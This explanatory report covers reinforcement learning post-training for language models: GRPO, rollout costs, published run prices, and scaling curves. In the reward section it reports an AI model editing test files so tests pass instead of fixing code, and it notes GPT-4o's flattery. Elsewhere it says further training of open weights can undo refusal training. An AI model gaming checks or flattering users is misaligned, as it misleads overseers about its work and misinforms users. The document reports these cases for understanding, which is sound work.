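# The falling cost of reinforcement learning post-training and what it means for AI safeguards

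## What is reinforcement learning post-training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning is older than language models and produced the programs that mastered chess and Go. Since late 2024, it has been a main way to teach language models to reason through long problems, write working software and use tools. It can also change how a model behaves, including which requests the model refuses.

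A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is what developers do next to make it useful. According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), the term began at OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

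The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models in the usual order of stages and published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with shorter rounds on selected documents and on long ones. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, which also trains a model to predict the next token, but on chosen prompts paired with good answers. Next came preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other, and finally RL.

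Supervised fine-tuning trains on a fixed set of examples, whereas in RL the model produces part of its own training data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the source of a cost that the earlier stages do not have. Every update changes the model, so the developer has to keep collecting new attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) found that old attempts are a poor substitute. It compared training on correct answers sampled once, from the starting model, with training on correct answers sampled afresh from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the fresh samples gave clearly better results later.

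### One step of training

A training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. For each prompt, the current model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, each with reasoning, any tool use and a final answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per batch. Each rollout could have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution, so a batch could contain up to about 11 million tokens.

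Each rollout then receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm compares this score with a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on that prompt, because a correct answer to an easy question gives little information about how the model should change. An older method, proximal policy optimization, gets its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the first, that learns to predict how well an attempt will go. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares each rollout with the others written for the same prompt. In the simplest variant, a rollout's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group.

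Suppose the model answers one question four times, and the first and last answers are right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the mean is 0.5. The advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The original GRPO formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group, which gives more weight to a rare success:

| Scores in the group | Mean | Score minus mean | Also divided by standard deviation |
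|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The choice seems to matter little in practice. Khatri and colleagues compared subtracting the mean alone with two ways of scaling the result, and all three performed similarly.

The step ends with an update to the model's weights, which raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Most versions also limit a token's effect on the update once its probability has moved far from what it was when the model generated the rollout. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which is crude because the update also reinforces any muddled passage in a correct answer. The new weights then go to the machines that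 generate text, and the next step begins.

The case in the bottom row of the table wastes compute. When every rollout in a group earns the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, though it took as much compute to generate as any other. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), which documents a training run on software-engineering tasks, reports that the system had to collect 1,393 rollouts per step on average to obtain the roughly 1,024 it could train on, so about a quarter of the attempts went unused. Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that all-correct groups also become more common as the model improves. A task set that is right for the first week of training can therefore be too easy by the third.

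### Why the rollouts take most of the time

If we count only arithmetic operations, generating the rollouts takes about a quarter of the compute, and training on them takes the rest. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the standard approximation that, for a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N.

Generation can take a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because a model writes one token at a time. Training can process all the tokens of a finished text together, so one reading of the weights from memory serves many tokens. In generation, the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token, along with a growing store of intermediate results from the text so far. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed. The processors spend much of their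 time waiting for data. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes in its cost estimates that RL achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate, against 15 to 35% for pretraining. As a hypothetical example, if generation used the chips a tenth as efficiently as the training pass did, its quarter of the arithmetic would take 77% of the time.

Uneven rollout lengths add to the delay. In the *FlashNext-RL* run, the median rollout had 29,000 tokens, but one in a hundred had more than 108,000, and a system that waits for a full batch is held up by the slowest rollout. Three of the four machines in that run only generated text, yet the fourth, which did the training, was still idle for three to twelve minutes of each step. Tasks that involve tools take even longer. Lambert reproduces Microsoft's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run, in which the median software-engineering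 attempt lasted 93 minutes and the median mathematics or science attempt lasted seven.

The share of each step's time spent on generation depends on the workload. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, while their own tests gave 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. Olmo 3 is again the best-documented case. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) attributes to generating rollouts 87% of the energy used to post-train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after the fine-tuning it shared with its sibling. The chips assigned to training sat idle about three quarters of the time. The cost of RL therefore depends heavily on the cost of running a model, and anything that makes models cheaper to run tends to make RL cheaper too.

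### Where the scores come from

The clearest rewards come from a program that checks the model's work, either by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running its code against a set of tests. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. It is hard for a model to raise its score through flattery, but the checker measures only what someone programmed it to measure. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, sometimes edited the test file to make all the tests pass instead of fixing the code. Raising the score without completing the task is called reward hacking.

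Developers can use human preferences to train for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and that model then scores the rollouts. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method, called RL from human feedback, standard in 2022. Its weakness is that people sometimes prefer the wrong thing. Patel and Kourabi partly attribute the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o to RL on data about what users liked.

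A third source is a judging model, another language model that grades each rollout against a written rubric. For example, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for answers to medical questions. Judging models extend RL to subjects with no answer key. They also require more computation, since the judge has to process every rollout it grades. Lambert lists graders among the reasons RL at the leading laboratories uses more computation than smaller runs would suggest.

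### What further training can change

Training a finished model further can change whether it refuses requests, what it can do, and what it tends to do. A single training run may change all three, but each kind of change requires different data and a different amount of work.

Refusal training, the narrowest of these, teaches a model to decline harmful requests, by showing it examples of requests and suitable replies or by rewarding it for declining when it should. The model must also learn to answer harmless requests, because one that refuses every chemistry question is useless to a chemistry student. OpenAI used RL with a judging model and a rubric in a method called deliberative alignment, and Patel and Kourabi report that it made models safer while reducing mistaken refusals. A model that declines to explain something may still hold the knowledge in its weights, and undoing the refusal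 exposes whatever knowledge is there without adding any.

Capability is what a model can do at its best. To raise it, a developer needs tasks at the edge of the model's current ability, a reliable way to score them, and many rollouts. Morrison and colleagues report that RL raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests, beyond what preference tuning had achieved. Those gains came on tasks where the model already succeeded some of the time. If the model never succeeds at a task and the reward only marks answers right or wrong, every rollout in a group scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

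A model's disposition is how it tends to behave across situations that nobody specified in advance. It includes whether the model flatters, whether it admits failure, and how far it will go to finish a task. GPT-4o's shift toward flattery was a change in disposition. It did not change the model's knowledge and had little to do with refusing requests. Dispositions are the hardest of the three to measure, because a tendency may appear only in circumstances that testers did not try.

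Who can make such changes depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen 3 models. Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning its developer also published its training data, code and intermediate versions. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot recall the copies or control how others train them further. Because refusal training is stored in those weights, further training can alter it. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own machines. Outsiders may still be able to apply RL to it, but on the company's terms. OpenAI, for example, has sold a service in which customers supply a grader and OpenAI updates the model.

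Someone who has a model's weights still needs enough memory to train them. Ordinary training takes several times the memory that running the model does, because it stores several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and the other of 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin tables contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full table. LoRA mostly saves memory. The whole model still has to run to produce each rollout, so LoRA reduces the equipment a small group needs much more than it reduces the cost of generation.

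### Two meanings of "the cost of RL"

People who say that RL is becoming more expensive usually mean that the leading laboratories are spending more on it. Lambert shows estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and RL rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. Total computing power has also grown. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing spending for all purposes at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for groups with ordinary resources.

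The other meaning is fixed-capability cost, which is the cost of bringing a given model to a stated level of performance. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency this way, as the cost a training strategy incurs before it first reaches a target quality. By this definition, a cheap method that levels off below the target is not efficient. The cost also depends on the starting model. A better open-weight model needs less RL to reach an old target, perhaps none, even if RL itself has not improved.

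The two costs can move in opposite directions, and for running models they plainly have. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of getting a given level of performance from a model falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Laboratory budgets multiplied over the same period. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. This trend in the price of running models cannot simply be carried over to training them. Part of it comes from cheaper chips and faster generation, which directly lower the cost of RL because rollouts are generated text. Another part comes from small models that learned by imitating large ones, and those savings exist only because somebody paid to train the large model first.

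## What does one training run cost?

Published costs for a single RL run range from less than $5 to more than $500,000. Almost all cover only the compute for the final, successful run. A developer can calculate that cost by multiplying hardware hours by an hourly rental price, or tokens by a training host's price per token.

### Paying by the hour

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the cost of a run as:

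cost = (steps × seconds per step ÷ 3,600) × number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour

In the guide's hypothetical example, a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each, which takes 125 hours. The run uses 64 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at $1.20 an hour each, so it costs $9,600.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the reasoning model R1-Zero from a base model with RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that the run used 512 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours. That is roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at the company's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The paper puts the whole project at 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000, including preparing fine-tuning data and training the finished R1 model.

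Those totals exclude the cost of pretraining the base model. Khatri and colleagues put the R1-Zero run's compute at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. That implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, which would cost more than $5 million at the same hourly rate.

The time per step is the hardest part of the formula to predict. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps averaged 69 seconds each. *Glasseek* (2026) reports that 100 steps of training a 9-billion-parameter search agent took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs, or 29 minutes per step. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter example would cost about $370,000 instead of $9,600.

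### Paying by the token

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells training by the token through a service called Tinker. The customer supplies the tasks and the scores, and the company runs the model and trains a LoRA add-on. It charges separately for reading prompts, generating rollouts and training on them.

One recent run can be priced both ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages, which the company Gnani.AI built from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Its RL stage had 40 steps, each with 128 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, so the team trained on 81,920 rollouts. The system also discarded 238 rollouts at the last step. If it discarded that many at every step, it generated about 91,440 in all. The median rollout at the last step had 2,527 tokens, and one in twenty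 had more than 10,276. If the lengths follow a long-tailed (lognormal) distribution, the mean is about 3,600 tokens.

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* still gave prices for Nemotron 3 Nano in November 2026, although the company had marked it as retiring. With an assumed 500 tokens per prompt, the run would cost about $320:

| Operation | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 46 million | $0.195 | $9 |
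| Generating rollouts | 329 million | $0.495 | $163 |
| Training on prompts and rollouts | 336 million | $0.44 | $148 |

Raj and colleagues recorded 763 GPU-hours on H200s, a newer version of the H100. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $2,300, seven times the hosted price. Part of the gap arises because a developer who rents machines pays while they start up, wait for slow rollouts or stand idle, whereas a Tinker customer pays only for tokens. The token estimate is probably also somewhat low, because some tasks involved tools, and a model using tools may have to reread the conversation at every turn.

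Hosted prices change quickly. On 17 July 2026, Thinking Machines raised its prices for reading and generating tokens by about 50% and for training by about 10%, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post for the competing firm Beam. If those percentages applied to Nemotron 3 Nano, the same run would have cost about $250 before the increase. The change affected RL customers more than fine-tuning customers because RL requires so much generation. Some prices have since fallen. The price of generating a million tokens with Qwen3.5-9B rose from $1.33 to about $2 in July, then fell to $0.81 by November.

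The choice of model has a much larger effect. With Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, generating tokens costs $25 per million and training on them costs $32 per million, so the same number of tokens would cost about $19,000. Thinking Machines bases its prices on the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, are cheaper for their size.

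### Runs with published costs

The largest dollar figure a developer has given for one of these runs is $534,700, from MiniMax, another Chinese company. The figure covers renting 512 H800s for three weeks to train MiniMax's M1 model with RL, and the company called it "an order of magnitude less than initially anticipated". Zhu and Kang write in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that M1 matched or outperformed Claude Opus 4 on benchmarks.

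At the other extreme, *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71. The run took under eight hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that rents for about 65 cents an hour. Training fit on this card because the method cut the memory required from 113 to 18 gibibytes.

Many research groups publish a model without saying what its training run cost. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of several such runs from published reports, training scripts and 2026 rental prices. These estimates appear below alongside the developers' own figures. "B" stands for billion parameters, MATH and its 500-problem subset MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and AIME is an American mathematics exam for school students.

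| Run | Model | GPU-hours | Cost | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1, 2025 | 456B | about 258,000 (H800) | $534,700 | General reasoning model | MiniMax |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | 660B | 101,000 (H800) | $202,000 | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | – | $103,000 (estimate) | MATH-500: 54.8% to 64.6% | Akgül and colleagues |
| Glasseek, 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,536 | about $4,600 at $3 an hour | Search agent | *Glasseek* |
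| Gnani.AI's Indic model, 2026 | 32B | 763 (H200) | about $2,300 at $3 an hour | MATH: 48.7% to 84.8% | Raj and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | $600 (estimate) | MATH-500: 37.4% to 70.6% | Akgül and colleagues |
| Open-RS3, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | – | $42 (estimate) | MATH-500: 43.6% to 45.4% | Akgül and colleagues |
| PocketRL-27B, 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 36 (RTX 5090) | $24 | MATH-500: 80.8% to 94.3% | Chung and Du |
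| PocketRL-7B, 2026 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 (RTX 5090) | $4.71 | MATH-500: 30.2% to 79.9% | Chung and Du |

Of the runs from 2026 in the table, Glasseek used the most GPU-hours. Leading laboratories' runs are almost certainly far larger. Khatri and colleagues cite an increase in RL compute of more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

Estimates of what one training run costs could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Akgül and colleagues put the run for PRIME-Zero, a public 7B model, at $190, while Chung and Du put it at $1,077. Their estimates for SimpleRL-Zoo are closer, at $600 and $788.

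The measured gain from training also depends on how the starting model is tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting point for PocketRL-7B, scored 30.2% on MATH-500 when it sampled its answers and 50.0% when it always chose the most likely next token. Training therefore added 50 points over the first score or 30 over the second.

Raj and colleagues attribute 81 to 83% of the Indic run's improvement on MATH to formatting. Before RL, the model often failed to put its final answer in the box where the grader looked for it, and training made this failure less common. The run also did damage by shifting the model's answers into English. On one set of reading questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because none of the rewards depended on the language of the answer.

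### Why the runs do not form a trend

The 43,000-fold gap between R1-Zero's $202,000 and PocketRL-7B's $4.71 overstates how much cheaper RL became in less than two years, because DeepSeek's model was nearly a hundred times larger and performed much better. Even PocketRL-27B, the stronger of Chung and Du's two models in the table, scored 51.1% on AIME 2024, against 77.9% for R1-Zero.

The choice of starting model can affect the result more than the amount spent. Akgül and colleagues estimate that SimpleRL-Zoo's training runs on three 7B models cost $600 each. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 33 points, Qwen2.5-7B gained 7 and Mistral-7B gained 1. Spending more on the same starting model does not guarantee a better result. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 24.6% across six mathematics tests after the $1,200 Open-Reasoner-Zero run, compared with 28.7% after the $200 SimpleRL-Zoo run.

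Later runs also tend to begin from stronger models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 80.8% on MATH-500 before Chung and Du trained it, slightly above PocketRL-7B's final score. The Indic model had already reached 72.9% on AIME 2025 through fine-tuning, and RL added only 1.5 points. Its RL stage looks small partly because the earlier stages were large. Fine-tuning took about 17,200 GPU-hours and continued pretraining about 35,000, so RL accounted for 1.4% of the compute Gnani.AI recorded for the released model.

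Costs vary just as much by task. The Glasseek run and Chung and Du's 100-step cost test on the 27B model each used 16 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 12,800 rollouts per run. The search agent needed about seven GPU-minutes per rollout. The mathematics model, though three times larger, needed only about ten GPU-seconds on a cheaper card. Its answers were limited to 3,000 tokens.

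Comparisons are more useful when the starting model and the test stay the same. Chung and Du tested six earlier models that also began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and estimated that they cost between $54 and $1,077 to train. Those models averaged between 38.3% and 45.2% across six mathematics tests, and PocketRL-7B averaged 43.0%. One earlier model, trained for an estimated $112, scored higher than PocketRL-7B. On this evidence, the cost of reaching roughly this level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 25.

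### What the final run leaves out

The $4.71 does not include the cost of finding the method. Chung and Du had an autonomous AI agent search for a way to train a 7B model on one card, then repeated and extended its experiments themselves. If an engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, one eight-hour day of labour costs about 170 times as much as training PocketRL-7B.

A research project also costs more than a single run because it needs many experiments. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) contains more than 240 RL runs, which cost about $100 each on average. Including tests and exploratory runs left out of the paper, the project cost $40,000 to $50,000, several hundred times the price of one run. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a single run took 240 to 288 H200 GPU-hours, and each ablation (a run that changes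 or removes one ingredient to see what it contributes) added about as many. At a much larger scale, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for a study whose largest run took 100,000.

The 763 GPU-hours for the Indic model likewise exclude tests, retries, ablations and abandoned runs. In one unsuccessful experiment, the team combined scores from a judging model with right-or-wrong checks on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The system discarded 35 to 49% of the groups with right-or-wrong scores because every rollout in them had earned the same score. Each step took 2.27 times as long as with the judge alone, and the team stopped the run after thirty steps.

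A group that copies a published recipe can avoid most of these costs. It still has to make the recipe work on its own model and tasks, but it does not have to pay to test all the ideas that failed.

Judging models are another expense, though developers sometimes include them in the cost of the run. *DeepTrans* (2025) describes a translation model whose RL run took about 2,000 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs, eight of which only ran the judge. Judging can also take a lot of compute when every rollout is compared with every other one, since a group of 16 rollouts contains 120 pairs. In one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues arranged each group in a ring and compared only neighbours, which reduced the work to 16 comparisons.

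When an outside company runs the judge, it bills for that separately. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) puts the cost of training a research agent at about $1,700, including $180 for calls to other companies' models. The project that produced the context-aware models made about 10,000 calls to GPT-5.4 to check edited images, in addition to its GPU-hours.

### Expert data and task environments

RL needs tasks with reliable scores, and Zhu and Kang argue that making these tasks costs more than the computing. They compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of companies that supply human-labelled data, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the compute cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

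That comparison probably overstates the importance of data. The companies' revenue includes work for all their customers, some of it for unsuccessful experiments, while the compute figure covers only the final training runs of selected models. Zhu and Kang also estimate that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, but they attribute much of the growth in data costs to Mercor and do not expect it to continue.

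Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend heavily on the assumption that people would charge $100 to produce each training sample. MiniMax used about 140,000 samples in M1's RL training, which would have cost $14 million at that price, 28 times the cost of the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 samples would have cost $60,000, against $360 for compute. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute if their $100 figure were ten times too high.

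However, $100 per example is an estimate of the cost of having people write the data from scratch, and neither developer is known to have paid that. Chung and Du trained on 8,552 problems from the public MATH dataset. At $100 each, those problems would be worth about $855,000, but they are free to download. Expert data is a large cost for a laboratory that needs new tasks at the edge of its best model's ability, but a group can spend little on it if public tasks already cover its goal.

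Agents train on task environments instead of questions with answers. Each environment contains files, tools, instructions, and a program that scores the outcome. How much a developer should spend on an environment depends on the cost of the compute used to train on it, and estimates of that cost differ widely. Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, has estimated that one attempt at a software-engineering task, called a rollout, costs $7.50, based on 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. If the developer uses a task five times and the model makes 64 attempts each time, the compute for that task costs $2,400. A lower estimate puts long rollouts at 10 cents to $1 and the compute for a hard task at $10 to $1,000. It assumes that many tasks are shorter and that companies pay perhaps a third of the public price for their own computing.

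Tinker's prices suggest that each estimate could be right for a different model. Generating 500,000 tokens costs about 67 cents with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, and $12.50 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Task length matters as much. Generating 29,000 tokens, the median in the *FlashNext-RL* run, would cost about 4 cents with the Qwen model and 73 cents with the Kimi model.

People also disagree about how much developers will spend on environments. If a task will use $2,400 of compute, it is reasonable to spend a similar amount on making it well, since a badly made task wastes that compute. Sceptics expect total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because a company can buy more chips much faster than it can get good tasks made. Developers can also spread an environment's cost by reusing it in several training runs, until models become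 too good to learn anything from it.

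## How much improvement does more reinforcement learning buy?

More RL usually makes a model better at the tasks it trains on, but each further gain takes more compute, and a run can reach a point where extra compute adds almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues measured this relationship in a 400,000-GPU-hour study published in October 2025. They named the resulting training recipe ScaleRL.

### A curve for predicting a run

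Most of the study's runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team set aside 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. The score was the share of attempts that were correct. They found that the scores from a stable run follow this curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- R is the score after C GPU-hours of training.
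- R0 is the score at the start.
- A is the performance ceiling, which the run approaches but does not pass.
- Cmid is the number of GPU-hours at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness of the climb around that midpoint.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose R0 is 0.30, A is 0.61, B is 1 and Cmid is 5,000 GPU-hours. The score is 0.455 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.548 after 20,000 and 0.595 after 100,000. The last 80,000 GPU-hours add about half as much to the score as the 15,000 before them.

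Rearranging the formula gives the cost of a chosen score:

C = Cmid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B)

Cmid multiplies everything else, so halving it halves the cost of any score the run can reach. Raising the ceiling makes new scores possible, and also makes scores near the old ceiling much cheaper. The table changes one value at a time in the same invented example:

| Change | GPU-hours to reach 0.55 | To reach 0.60 | To reach 0.62 |
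|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,800 | 150,000 | Impossible |
| Cmid falls from 5,000 to 2,500 | 10,400 | 75,000 | Impossible |
| A rises from 0.61 to 0.645 | 13,200 | 33,300 | 64,000 |
| R0 rises from 0.30 to 0.45 | 8,300 | 75,000 | Impossible |

Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours in their largest run. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the unsteady start, and it predicted a ceiling of 0.645. Scores from the second half stayed close to the curve's predictions. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data, predicting that the model would eventually get every problem right.

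This was a fairly easy test, because there was little room for the prediction to be wrong. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Returns had also become poor, since the second 50,000 GPU-hours added only about 5% of the possible gain.

### What raised the ceiling and what saved compute

The ceilings from three independent runs of the same recipe varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below about 0.02 as noise. Larger batches, longer rollouts and a larger model each raised the ceiling by more than that. The final column below is calculated from their fitted values.

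| Run | Ceiling (A) | Cmid, GPU-hours | B | GPU-hours for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8B run, 768 rollouts per batch | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 12,000 |
| 2,048 rollouts per batch | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 62,000 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 54,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 25,000 |

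The larger batch is a bad choice when compute is limited. If both 8B runs started from a score of 0.30, the curve for the larger batch would overtake the standard one only after about 38,000 GPU-hours. Scout, the larger model, passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, although that figure excludes the compute used to pretrain it.

Some changes to the algorithm also raised the ceiling. The machines that generate rollouts and the machines that train on them run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer rules for limiting how much a single token can affect an update, CISPO and GSPO, also had clearly higher ceilings than the widely used DAPO.

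Other choices mainly saved compute. In a method called PipelineRL, the generating machines receive new weights as soon as the trainers finish them and continue without pausing, even in the middle of a rollout. Training reached a similar ceiling sooner because fewer machines sat idle. How the algorithm averages over tokens also affected speed more than the final score.

The division between the two kinds of change is less firm than these results suggest, because a fix that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe can add almost nothing to a good one. After combining the best choices, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and nearly every version reached about the same ceiling. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model, though the fix still helped Scout. Going back to DAPO mostly slowed the run, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77.

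### How far the curve can be trusted

An S-shaped curve looks almost straight in the middle, and most runs end before they level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps. They fitted both the S-shaped ScaleRL curve and a log-linear curve, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over those 200 steps.

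Training then continued to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight-line forecast, while a model trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-curve forecast predicts. Both forecasts worked well on mathematics tests but less well on coding and planning. The weaker results on coding and planning point to a limitation of the ScaleRL result, because Khatri and colleagues took their main test problems from the same collection as their training problems.

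Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that nobody can reliably estimate a ceiling from a run that stops well short of it. They used chess to study the quality of the starting model, which the ScaleRL formula holds fixed. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles.

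Models that were better at predicting human moves before RL scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. If it holds for much larger models, a group that uses a better open-weight model starts with a higher score and gains more from the same increase in RL compute.

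### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

A curve for one run does not show how much compute it takes to improve from one frontier model to the next, because a laboratory can keep raising the ceiling by changing the model, the tasks and the training recipe. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford tries to estimate this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using charts published by OpenAI. He compares RL with inference, the compute a finished model uses to answer. For a reasoning model, more inference mostly means thinking for longer.

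When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it showed how the model's AIME score rose with RL compute and with inference compute. Increasing RL compute roughly a hundredfold raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a similar increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

The RL line was thus about half as steep. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to make the same gain. Inference needed two, so RL needs four, or 10,000 times more compute. That figure is rough, since at exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more.

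In a later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and its successor o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, which is close to the same slope. Ord also points out that o3, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much RL as o1, could match o1's results with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks. That would fit the pattern if OpenAI trained GPT-5 with ten times as much RL as o3, but it has not published the figure.

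SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Better pretraining therefore cannot explain the gains. Better training tasks and algorithms still could, and OpenAI's charts do not separate their effects from that of the extra compute.

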